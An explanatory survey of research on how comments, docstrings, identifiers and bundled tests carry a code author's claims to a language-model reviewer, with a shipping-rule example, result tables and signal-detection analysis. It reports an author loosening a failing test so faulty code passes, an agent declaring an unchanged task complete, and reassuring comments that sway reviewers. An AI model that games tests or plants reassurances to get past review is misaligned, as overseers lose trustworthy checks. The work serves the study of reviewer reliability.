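# How comments, docstrings and bundled tests carry the author's claims to a model reviewer

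## How the author's view of the code reaches the reviewer

In code review, someone other than a program's writer reads it to find faults before it goes into use. Language models now do part of this work. In the simplest arrangement, one model, the author, writes a program, and a second model, the reviewer, reads it and gives a verdict on whether it meets a specification. The specification states what the code must do and does not come from the author. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language models as judges of software, reports that such reviewers are used where people cannot read everything and runnable tests are missing, and that their verdicts help rank competing solutions and select patches.

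By the time the author finishes, it has a history that includes the conversation with the user, a plan, abandoned attempts and reasons for its choices. An information barrier is a rule or mechanism that keeps this history from the reviewer. Jarmak (2026) argues for one in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The context that produced the code is already committed to a plan and contains explanations of its choices, so a second pass in the same context keeps the same selection of evidence and many of the same blind spots. Jarmak recommends a separate reviewer that starts from the acceptance criteria and the finished work, and is told that it did not write the code and must actively test each claim.

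Jarmak also concedes that this reviewer may still "receive the same misleading documentation". The barrier blocks the conversation but has to let through the artifact, which is everything the author hands over: code, comments, docstrings, names and tests. Much of that is plain English. Author framing is anything in the artifact that conveys the author's belief about the code without changing what the code does.

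### Independent verification and validation

Software engineers separated the writer from the checker long before language models existed. The standard text is IEEE 1012, first published as IEEE (1986). It covers verification, which asks whether software matches its specification, and validation, which asks whether it serves its intended use. An annex to the 2004 edition, published as IEEE (2005), defines independent verification and validation by three kinds of independence. Managerial and financial independence concern who directs the checkers and who pays them. Technical independence, the kind that matters for a model reviewer, means that the checkers took no part in development and should formulate their "own understanding of the problem". According to the annex, checkers from inside the developing organisation can overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from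 the developers.

NASA requires independent verification and validation for human spaceflight and for projects costing over a billion dollars, under the rules that its *SWE-141* explains. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on Space Shuttle software, is stricter than IEEE in requiring that the checking team always form its understanding "without influence from the development team".

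Nobody can meet that demand literally, because the same committee describes checkers who analyse the developers' own requirements, design, code and test plans. The workable reading is that checkers may look at the developers' material but should treat it as something to examine. The current edition of the standard, IEEE (2025), supports this reading because its definition of software includes the related documentation, which makes a docstring one more thing to verify.

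*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In its document-writing system, one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Access rights enforce this restriction, so the third agent could not open the sources even if its instructions told it to. Waites contrasts this with blind peer review, which depends on good behaviour because reviewers can look for the author's identity and authors can fail to anonymise their papers properly. Access rights prevent the first problem but not the second, because the reviewer still sees whatever the author put in the document. Waites reports observations from a working system without a controlled comparison, so the benefit of such a barrier for code review still needs to be measured.

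### A shipping rule that fails at 100

A small example shows what can travel inside the code. The specification reads: shipping is free for orders of 100 or more and otherwise costs 5. The author delivers this Python:

```python
def shipping_cost(total):
    """Return the shipping cost: free for orders above 100, otherwise 5."""
    # Checked the boundary at 100.
    qualifies_for_free_shipping = total > 100
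    return 0 if qualifies_for_free_shipping else 5


def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert shipping_cost(100) == 5
```

The function uses `>`, so an order of exactly 100 fails the comparison and the customer pays 5 for shipping, although the specification makes it free. The function correctly returns 5 at 99 and 0 at 101. If the shop prices in whole units, the function is wrong only at 100. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes the error.

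The docstring, comment and test all make the faulty code look correct. The docstring describes the code accurately but contradicts the specification. The comment reports a check without describing it. The test passes on the faulty function and would fail on the repaired one, so it can mislead both a reviewer that runs it and a programmer who later fixes the fault. The file is internally consistent, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the code with the specification.

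In a second version of the example, the project came with a test that expected 0 for an order of 100. The author's code failed it, and the author loosened the test until it passed:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert shipping_cost(100) in (0, 5)
```

This test passes on both the faulty function and the repaired one. It is still named as a boundary test, but its result doesn't show the reviewer which side of the boundary 100 falls on.

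### The channels that stay open

Several lines of research treat source code as two kinds of text. *NatGen* (2022), on training models to write natural-looking code, distinguishes a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, from a natural channel of names and comments that people use to understand the program. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) similarly distinguishes the machine that executes a program from the human who works out what it means. A model reviewer that does not run the code is in the human's position. It reads the comment about the boundary, which a compiler skips, along with the comparison on the next line.

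The author's view can pass through at least these parts of the artifact:

- Comments, which the machine ignores and in which the author can write anything at all.
- Docstrings, which sit inside a function or module and describe it. Python keeps them as part of the program, so a tool that deletes only comments leaves them in place.
- Names of variables, functions and tests. `qualifies_for_free_shipping` presents the comparison as the correct rule for free shipping. The program would run identically if the variable had the name `x`.
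- Bundled tests, meaning tests that the author wrote or edited and delivered with the code. They run, but the author chose the inputs and the expected answers.
- Text inside the program, such as error messages and log lines. An error message reading "free shipping requires more than 100" would repeat the misreading in yet another place.

Deleting the comments from code leaves much of the author's wording behind, because the identifiers, the names that programmers choose, remain. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) puts identifiers at almost 70 percent of all characters in code. *DeCoMa* (2025), a method for finding hidden watermarks in collections of code, also records strings, the text inside the program, when it looks for changes in the natural channel. Error messages are awkward to remove when stripping out framing before review, because users may see them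 and removing them changes what the program does.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a set of such cues on model reviewers in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. The cues include comments that claim expertise, declare the code correct or misdescribe the task. They also include altered variable names and functions that are never called, which make a program look more elaborate than it is. Uncalled functions contain no statement by the author, so the look of the code may matter as well as its wording.

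### Opinions, descriptions and evidence

Some of what comments, docstrings and tests tell a reviewer is much more useful than the rest. "Checked the boundary at 100" is a claim about quality that gives the reviewer nothing to check the code against, since the author could write the same words beside a correct or an incorrect comparison. Moon and colleagues used an even simpler claim, the phrase "correct code" at the top of a program.

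The docstring "Free for orders above 100" describes behaviour, so a reviewer can compare it first with the code, which it matches, and then with the specification, which it does not. But the reviewer may stop after the first comparison, or use the docstring in place of the specification because it is shorter and closer to the code.

A passing test is stronger evidence than a comment because someone ran the program and it returned a value. How much stronger depends on the test. According to Jarmak, a pass establishes that a specific check, in a specific configuration and on a specific version of the artifact, did not fail. It does not establish that the change is correct. In the shipping example, the pass shows only that the function returns 5 at 100, and that return value is the fault.

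Agreement among the docstring, comment, name and test doesn't show that the code is correct, because a single misreading of "100 or more" could have produced all four. Jarmak reports a practitioner's account of a similar failure. An agent resumed a task and found a nearly completed checklist and a clean working directory, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, again without changing a file. The clues it relied on all came from the same failed attempt. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

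### Framing and prompt injection

Author framing resembles indirect prompt injection, a better-known problem in which someone places instructions inside material that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a log entry. A comment in the shipping file reading "reviewers must approve this function" would be an injection because it is an order, whereas "Checked the boundary at 100" is a claim about the code that might be true.

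A reviewer can follow a blanket rule to obey no instruction in the code under review. It cannot as easily disregard every assertion there, because comments also record real constraints, such as a quirk in another system that the code has to work around. Jarmak's decisive backstop against injection is to limit the tools, data and credentials that a model can reach once hostile text has redirected it. These limits do little against framing, because giving a verdict is the reviewer's job, and it can wrongly accept the shipping function without using any forbidden tool.

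Framing can also occur without any intent to deceive. The author of the shipping function may have misread the specification and honestly documented its misreading. Models may also write comments out of habit, because they learn from human code, where comments are customary. If graders in training prefer code that looks finished and well explained, a model could learn to add reassuring comments whether or not it checked anything. An author that wanted to slip a fault past review could write the same comment. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how models look for security flaws, considers both hostile and helpful uses of such cues. The reviewer usually can't tell an honest comment from a dishonest one, and the author's intent makes no difference to the verdict.

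### False acceptances and false alarms

A false acceptance is a faulty program that the reviewer labels correct, such as the shipping function with `>`. A false alarm is a correct program or line that the reviewer labels faulty, such as the repaired function with `>=`. The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs labeled correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs labeled faulty. Published names for these errors vary. A "false positive" is a false acceptance where "positive" means "the code conforms", but in work on bug detection it usually means a false alarm.

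A reviewer can easily reduce false acceptances by rejecting more programs, or false rejections by accepting more. At the extreme, a reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a faulty program. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, show something close to this. They paired correct and faulty solutions to the same programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met its written requirement. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 faulty programs and wrongly rejected 184 correct ones when the prompt asked for only a yes or no. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, false acceptances fell to about zero, but false rejections rose to 451, or 87.9 percent of the correct programs. Reporting only false acceptances would make this change look like a great success, even though the total number of wrong verdicts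 more than doubled.

Models often raise false alarms about boundaries like the one in the shipping rule. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code, and 553 of them, about 13 percent, alleged a nonexistent boundary error. An objection to `>` in the shipping function therefore doesn't show that the reviewer understood the specification, because it might object to `>=` as well. The only way to find out is to show it both versions.

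Framing makes it even more important to count both false alarms and false acceptances, because a cue can push verdicts in one direction without making the reviewer any better at telling correct code from incorrect code. Moon and colleagues call it positive bias when a superficial cue draws the reviewer towards "correct" whatever the truth, and negative bias when it draws the reviewer towards "incorrect". Positive bias lowers false alarms and raises false acceptances, so an experiment that used only correct programs would credit a reassuring comment with improving the review. Negative bias can also make a reviewer look better than it is. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* suggests that presenting code as the work of a first-time contributor may improve the detection of flaws, but a reader would also want to know how many correct programs the reviewer then rejects.

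A reviewer can correctly reject a program and still miss its fault. It might reject the shipping function for not handling negative totals, which the specification never mentions, and overlook the faulty comparison at 100. Counting verdicts scores that review as a success, while counting by line records a false alarm and a missed fault, which is closer to what the programmer acting on the review will experience. Jin and Chen therefore also compare the models' explanations with the known fault in each program.

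## What withholding the development history removes

An author's development history contains reassurances that could sway a reviewer, but it also contains evidence, such as the output of programs the author ran. Withholding the history could therefore make a review better or worse.

### A verifier with and without the agent's history

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, tested this on agents that repair real software. Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5-Coder, made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from public Python projects. A second model, the verifier, then picked one attempt per problem. This was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that ran no code. It read the task, the final patch (the resulting change to the code) and the trajectory, which is the agent's history of written thoughts, actions and the output they produced.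 It then predicted YES or NO for whether the attempt was correct, and each attempt's score was

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

Jain and colleagues also trained verifiers with parts of this input missing. The full verifier classified 71.8 percent of attempts correctly, and the attempt it scored highest was correct for 42.8 percent of the problems. The verifier given only the patch reached 68.0 and 37.6 percent. A third version, which appears to have had the trajectory without the thoughts, reached 68.8 and 41.4 percent. A single attempt by the agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems, and a perfect verifier choosing among all 26 attempts would have reached 64.4 percent.

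Withholding the history made this verifier worse. Jain and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the verifier relies on heuristics, since only the patch determines whether an attempt is correct. But evidence about a patch can come from outside it, and a trajectory records what happened when the agent ran the code. It is unclear how much the agent's thoughts contributed. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3 points, which was most of the loss from removing the whole trajectory. But it lowered the rate of picking a correct attempt by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.2 for removing the whole trajectory.

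A wrong attempt that the verifier accepted shows more directly how the agent's thoughts might mislead. The attempt addressed an issue in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Jain and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, as the verifier produced its verdict of YES. One of the two passages with the highest attention was a checklist in which the agent reported that it had "Ensured edge cases are handled". The other began "Great! The fix works." This is a single illustrative case, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict. An information barrier would have kept both passages from the verifier, but the agent could have written the same sentences in a docstring.

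Running the code added evidence that reading it did not. A method that ranked attempts by running generated tests and the project's existing tests picked a correct attempt for 43.7 percent of the problems. Combining this method with the full verifier raised the figure to 51.0 percent.

### Review in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers that had seen different amounts of the author's conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as business days by testing for `weekday() >= 6` instead of `>= 5`.

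The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews:

- Self-review took place in the session that had produced the artifact, with the whole conversation in view.
- Repeated self-review added a second pass in that session, with the first review also in view.
- Subagent review took place in a new session that received the user's original request and the artifact.
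- Cross-context review took place in a new session that received only the artifact.

A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location, shared words and error type. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the review found, and F1 combines the two. The table gives averages over all usable runs.

| Condition | Findings per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code |
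|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-context review | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Self-review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Subagent review | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Repeated self-review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

Cross-context review found slightly fewer planted errors than self-review, but it produced fewer findings that matched no planted error, 3.1 per artifact against 4.2. Some of those unmatched findings may have been real defects. The difference in F1 is not statistically significant (p = 0.26, corrected for multiple comparisons). Only its advantage over repeated self-review is significant (p = 0.004). A second review therefore seems to work better in a fresh session, but the data do not establish that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

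The paper's first version made a broader claim but tested only the first run, in which cross-context review scored 37.2 percent and self-review 25.7. In the second run self-review was ahead, 28.6 to 25.0. Song later excluded the third self-review run because 92 percent of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Cross-context review would beat all three alternatives significantly if that run were included, so the broader claim depends on unverified records.

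A difference in language also complicates the comparison. Many of the cross-context reviews were in English, while the self-reviews were in Korean, and the matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. English may have helped the model reason, or the program may have undercounted correct findings written in English.

### What the reviewers had in front of them

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the artifacts and the four conditions and added three reviewers from other developers (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each new reviewer examined the artifacts with and without the original request, in three runs, which brought the total to ten conditions and 900 sessions.

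The first version of this follow-up mislabelled two of the original conditions, listing cross-context review as having unrestricted information and subagent review as lacking a fresh context. In the experiment's code, the cross-context reviewer never receives the request, and the subagent starts with a fresh context. Moving from self-review to cross-context review therefore removes both the conversation and the request, which is the closest thing to a specification in this experiment.

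Subagent review comes closer to testing the effect of an information barrier alone, because it removes the conversation but keeps the request. Its F1 score was 3.3 points lower than that of self-review. Song did not test this difference for significance, but the result does not suggest that removing the conversation alone improves a review.

Removing the conversation also had little visible effect on which errors the model found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors both found, divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 59.9 percent between a cross-context review and a self-review, and 52.2 percent between two cross-context reviews. Changing the model made more difference, since the overlap between cross-context reviews and GPT-5.4's reviews was 46.1 percent.

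Withholding the request from the other developers' models changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences either. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or internal contradictions, which a reader can often spot without knowing what the user asked for, unlike the fault in the shipping function. The results therefore don't show that reviewers can do without a specification.

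For the follow-up, Song also audited the records of all 900 sessions. The records of the 540 sessions with other developers' models include a model name, a duration and a timestamp. The 360 sessions with Claude contain no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files share one timestamp. Song removed 14 failed calls to the other models that had been counted as reviews with no findings. Song calls the remaining Claude records unverified, and no record exists of the prompts those sessions actually received. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files in its working directory, and no record shows which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but enforced access rights of the kind Waites describes would have ruled out the possibility that it read them.

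Neither paper says whether the ten code artifacts contained comments, docstrings or tests by the author. If they did, the reviewer received them, because the procedure discards the conversation but passes on the artifact's text. They might even have helped the reviewer, because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after the artifacts were complete. An older comment would have described the correct behaviour and contradicted the error, unless the planting session changed it too. In the shipping function, by contrast, the docstring and the code contain the same mistake. Song's experiments therefore cannot show how much the author's framing harms a reviewer that never saw the conversation.

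### Hiding who wrote the code

A review can also hide the author's identity, as in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), where a model judges a finished implementation without knowing who wrote it. This review setting is part of a benchmark built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, in which coding agents work through chains of 20 requests.

Ten models served as both authors and reviewers. For each author, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 faulty implementations, which had failed hidden tests for the request or broken an earlier test. They paired each with a correct implementation from another attempt by the same author at the same request. Each reviewer received 2,180 programs, half of them faulty. Cuadron and Gupta rewrote each project's git history, its record of changes, to remove identifying metadata. The reviewer worked in a fresh container,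 could write and run its own tests, and could accept, reject or abstain.

The reviewers were right 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0 percent of the faulty programs and rejected 7.8 percent of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4 percent of the faulty programs but rejected 58.4 percent of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta combine the two rates in Youden's J:

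J = share of faulty programs rejected + share of correct programs accepted − 1.

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.15. Astra scored 0.01, so its lower rate of false acceptances came almost entirely from rejecting more programs overall, including correct ones. These were difficult cases, because the author had submitted the faulty programs as finished work. The reviewers' own test suites ran in 94 to 98 percent of reviews, but only 1.8 to 12.8 percent of the suites, depending on the reviewer, failed the faulty program and passed its correct twin.

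Some reviewers still favoured their own work when no names were shown. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own faulty programs, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other authors' faulty programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, 14 to 34 percent compared with 45 to 61 percent. Something in the code must have caused this, perhaps a familiar style or an interpretation of the request that author and reviewer shared.

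Every review in this setting was blind, so the results don't measure how much blinding helped. They do show that a reviewer can be separated from the author, have tools and still be close to useless as a check. Rewriting the git history also removes only part of what an author leaves behind, because it doesn't change the wording inside the source files.

### Where review tools draw the line

Some tools already start a reviewer without the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can launch a separate session with nothing carried over, and Song used this for the reviews by Claude. In Song's experiments, the new session's prompt contained either the artifact alone or the artifact with the user's request.

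Other reviewers work on a pull request, a proposed change submitted with its author's title and description. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten programming languages, and 1,505 review comments that human engineers had verified. The paper tested five models with different ways of fetching related code from the project, including a "no context" condition that fetched none. The reviewer received the same title and description in every condition.

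The "no context" condition still included the author's account of the change, in the title and description. In this condition, the models found between 27.4 and 47.1 percent of the verified problems, with precision between 5.6 and 11.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues never removed the title and description, so these scores cannot show whether the author's account helped or misled the reviewers.

The development history is worth passing on because a reviewer needs to know what a change is for, and a pull request may come with no specification other than the author's description. Zhang and colleagues count pull-request information and the contents of other files as repository-wide context, which 233 of their 1,505 comments require. But a description can also repeat the author's misreading. If the shipping function's author had titled the change "Free shipping above 100", a reviewer with no other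 specification would have found that the code matched the title.

Even if the description were also withheld, the author's words would remain in the code. The patch-only verifier and the artifact-only session are the strictest designs here, but a patch contains every line the author added, including comments, docstrings and any new tests.

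## Comments that say the code is correct

Even the strictest barrier lets the source file through, and a comment calling the code correct is the easiest thing for an author to add to that file. Moon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such a comment changes the verdict. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures do not describe current reviewers.

### One line added to 2,000 programs

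Moon and colleagues took human-written solutions from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a programming competition, in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they chose 200 problems and randomly drew one correct and one incorrect solution to each, which gave 2,000 programs. The incorrect programs ran but produced wrong answers, so a reviewer could not reject them for a compilation error. The researchers deleted all the original comments and added the comment "correct code" at the top of every program, correct or incorrect.

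The reviewer received the problem description and the program, but no tests or reference solution, and could not run any code. Its instructions were to reason through the logic, consider edge cases and finish with either "correct" or "incorrect".

The table shows the share of programs each reviewer accepted. Moon and colleagues report each language separately, and the averages over the five languages are calculated from their figures.

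| Reviewer | Correct programs accepted, no comment | Correct programs accepted, "correct code" | Faulty programs accepted, no comment | Faulty programs accepted, "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 92.8% | 40.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.8% | 54.9% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.0% | 34.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
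| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 34.4% |

The comment raised both rates for all six reviewers in all five languages. It affected the two Llama models most, and a model built for code did no better. CodeLlama 34B accepted 79 percent of the faulty Python programs without the comment. With it, the model accepted 98 percent of them and every correct Python program.

Asking the reviewer to work more carefully helped only a little. In a further test on Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test cases and worked through them in its reasoning, still without running the code. The comment raised its acceptance of faulty programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary prompt. The increase for correct programs hardly changed (8.1 points, compared with 8.4). In Moon and colleagues' worked examples, a reviewer that saw a claim of correctness reasoned soundly about a faulty program, then gave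 a verdict that did not fit its reasoning. If that is typical, the comment affects the verdict more than the reading of the code, but a few examples can't establish this.

### Claims of expertise

An author can also claim expertise in a comment. Moon and colleagues wrote ten comments that attributed the program to an expert, and put one, chosen at random, at the top of each program. In one example, the program should print the number of primes up to 300, but it starts its trial divisions at 1. Since 1 divides every number, the program never counts a prime and prints 0. The reviewer rejected this program, but accepted it once a comment said a code expert had generated it.

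That example is not typical. Averaged over the five languages, the expert comments changed each reviewer's acceptance rate by at most about 2 points, for both correct and faulty programs. GPT-4o became slightly more lenient, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B became slightly stricter.

Comments that attributed the program to a beginner lowered acceptance more than claims of expertise raised it. Averaged over languages, acceptance of correct programs fell by 12.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.3 points for GPT-4o mini. Acceptance of faulty programs fell by 5 to 6 points for both models.

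The expert comments had surprisingly little effect, given that all ten also say the code is correct. The bare comment "correct code" moved the verdicts far more than a full sentence that made the same claim and gave a reason to believe it. One possible explanation is that the reviewer has to end its answer with the word "correct", so the comment supplies the verdict. Another is that "correct code" looks like a label somebody attached after checking, whereas the longer sentence reads like advertising. Moon and colleagues tested only one wording of the bare claim, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, it is also unclear whether a comment such as "Checked the boundary at 100" in the shipping function would have had an effect of the same size.

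### Leniency and the ability to tell good code from bad

The comment made the reviewers more likely to accept both correct and faulty programs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, can show whether the reviewers became worse at telling them apart or merely more willing to accept.

The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an overall impression of each program, which can be treated as a score. Correct programs score higher than faulty ones on average, but the scores of the two groups overlap. The reviewer accepts every program whose score exceeds a threshold. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average scores of correct and faulty programs, in standard deviations. Its criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. The reviewer is strict if c is positive and lenient if c is negative.

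Both follow from the acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of faulty programs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct programs accepted) + z(share of faulty programs accepted)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Take Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the C++ programs. The acceptance rates come from Moon and colleagues, but the rest of the calculation is not in their paper. Without the comment, the model accepted 65.2 percent of the correct programs and 20.7 percent of the faulty ones:

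d′ = 0.39 − (−0.82) = 1.21

c = −½ × (0.39 − 0.82) = 0.21

With the comment, it accepted 81.8 and 36.5 percent:

d′ = 0.91 − (−0.35) ≈ 1.25

c = −½ × (0.91 − 0.35) = −0.28

Sensitivity (d′), the model's ability to tell good code from bad, changed by only 0.04, which is well within the standard error of about 0.14 for 200 programs of each kind. But the criterion moved by half a standard deviation, from strict to lenient, so the comment lowered the standard that a program had to meet.

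The other reviewers show the same pattern. The averages in the table give a change in d′ of no more than about 0.1 for each of the six reviewers, and a fall in c of between 0.3 and 0.9. The theory assumes that both groups of scores follow normal curves with equal spread, which a single pair of acceptance rates cannot test, but the raw counts show the same pattern. With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 33 more of the 200 correct C++ programs and about 32 more of the 200 faulty ones. Its overall accuracy stayed between 72 and 73 percent, so a test that reported only accuracy would have found no effect.

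The comment still does some harm. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, the share of accepted programs that were faulty rose from 24 to 31 percent. If nine programs in ten were correct, that share would rise from 3.4 to 4.7 percent, and the comment would also prevent many unjustified rejections. Whether leniency is worth it depends on how often the author is wrong and how much harm a missed fault does. The owner of the review process should make that choice, but a comment like this one lets the author make it.

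The experiment also added the comment to every program, so the comment was no evidence that any particular program was correct. If an author wrote "correct code" only after actually checking the program, the comment would give the reviewer some information, and d′ could rise. But the reviewer would need to know how reliable that author's past claims had been, which the comment doesn't include.

### Claims about one of two answers

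*Bias in the Loop*, from April 2026, tested how claims affect a reviewer choosing between two candidate answers. It used 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench, where tests had already established which answer in each pair was correct. The pairs covered writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. The claims appeared in the reviewer's prompt as notes about the two answers, not as comments in the code. They always favoured the first answer, which was correct in half of the trials with the two open models.

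The note closest to a claim of correctness described the first answer as a revision edited for clarity and correctness, and the second as the unrefined draft. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, had the following results on writing code.

| Note in the prompt | Right choice when the first answer is correct | Right choice when the second answer is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
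| First answer is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| First answer follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The averages are again calculated from the published figures. They stay level while the two columns move in opposite directions, as in the C++ example, though this is a different kind of task. The note changed which answer the model leaned towards but not how well it could tell them apart. The expert note again had the weaker effect, a shift of about 4 points.

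Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, followed the notes much more closely. When told that the first answer was the refined one, it chose that answer in 87 percent of the pairs where that answer was correct and in 83 percent of the pairs where it was wrong. Without any note, though, the model chose correctly in only 53 percent of the pairs, barely better than chance, so it had little judgement for the notes to override.

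This evidence has two weaknesses. A general-purpose Qwen configuration, apparently Qwen3-4B, gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44 percent of inputs. To save money, the study gave the notes to the third reviewer, a GPT model of unstated version, only when the favoured answer was correct. That reviewer's accuracy on writing code rose from 80.0 to 89.2 percent under the refined note, but this setup cannot distinguish better judgement from simply trusting the note.

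The GPT figures also look irregular. The value 97.50 percent appears 16 times in the results, across groups of different sizes, and no result exceeds it. One of those groups has 184 items, and no whole number out of 184 comes to 97.50 percent. The paper's introduction also gives one note a figure that the full results list for a different note. Most of the evidential support comes from the Qwen results, where the correct answer appeared in both positions.

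### A null result in security review

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Thornton, who works in security, tested whether misleading comments stop a model from finding security weaknesses. He or she wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), mostly between 15 and 60 lines long. Each contained one known weakness that conventional scanning tools detected.

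Each program had several versions with identical code but different comments. The main comparison was between code without comments and code with comments stating that the dangerous part was safe, for example because someone had already examined it. Eight models searched each program for weaknesses. In the table, "newly missed" counts the weaknesses that a model found without the comments but missed with them, and "newly found" counts the reverse.

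| Reviewer | Detected, bare code | Detected, reassuring comments | Newly missed | Newly found | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
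| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which considers only the programs whose outcome changed. If the comments had no effect, losses and gains should be about equal, and they were, with 48 new misses and 53 new detections across all eight models. Thornton attributes the 14 new misses among the five commercial models to the comments, including three on one Java program with multi-step authorisation. But those models also gained 13 detections, and each ran only once per program, so ordinary variation between runs could account for both numbers.

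More elaborate reassurances seemed at first to improve detection by 2 to 11 points. Thornton traced most of this to the choice of programs. Only the first 30 programs received the elaborate comments, none of them was in Java, and models found the weaknesses in those programs more easily even without comments. On the same programs, the elaborate comments hid weaknesses no better than the simple ones.

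The commercial models' detection rates started near 100 percent, which left less room for an effect to show. If the comments had made these reviewers more lenient by half a standard deviation, as they did Claude 3.5 Sonnet on C++, then by the threshold calculation detection would have fallen from 95 to about 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 72 to about 54 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates fell by only one point. A high starting point therefore can't explain the null result, although the study could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

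The scoring is a more serious concern. A program counted the weakness as found if the model's response contained any keyword listed for that weakness. Some of the reassuring comments named the weakness in order to deny it, so a reviewer that repeated the denial could have been counted as finding the weakness. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel because the same keywords apply to both versions, but this error would not cancel, because the bare code has no comment to repeat. In a small audit, 1 of 14 responses to the elaborate comments was a repeated denial of this kind. With so few responses, the true rate could be from zero to about 20 percent.

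Another result makes widespread echoing less likely. In some versions, truthful comments explicitly warned of the weakness, but they raised detection by the commercial models by at most 3 points. If the reviewers had simply repeated the comments, they should have scored close to 100 percent. The comments seem to have done little to either help or mislead them.

The benchmark also contained no safe programs, so nobody can measure these models' false-alarm rates or calculate d′ or c for them. The comments did not suppress detection, but they might have led the reviewers to raise more or fewer false alarms on safe code.

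### Why the two experiments might disagree

Every weakness in Thornton's programs belonged to a known category, and a reviewer can often recognise such a pattern from a few lines without knowing what the program is for. The faulty contest programs had no such pattern, because each was wrong only in relation to its task. The shipping function is similar, because `total > 100` does not look dangerous in itself. When the code shows less evidence of a fault, a comment can influence the verdict more.

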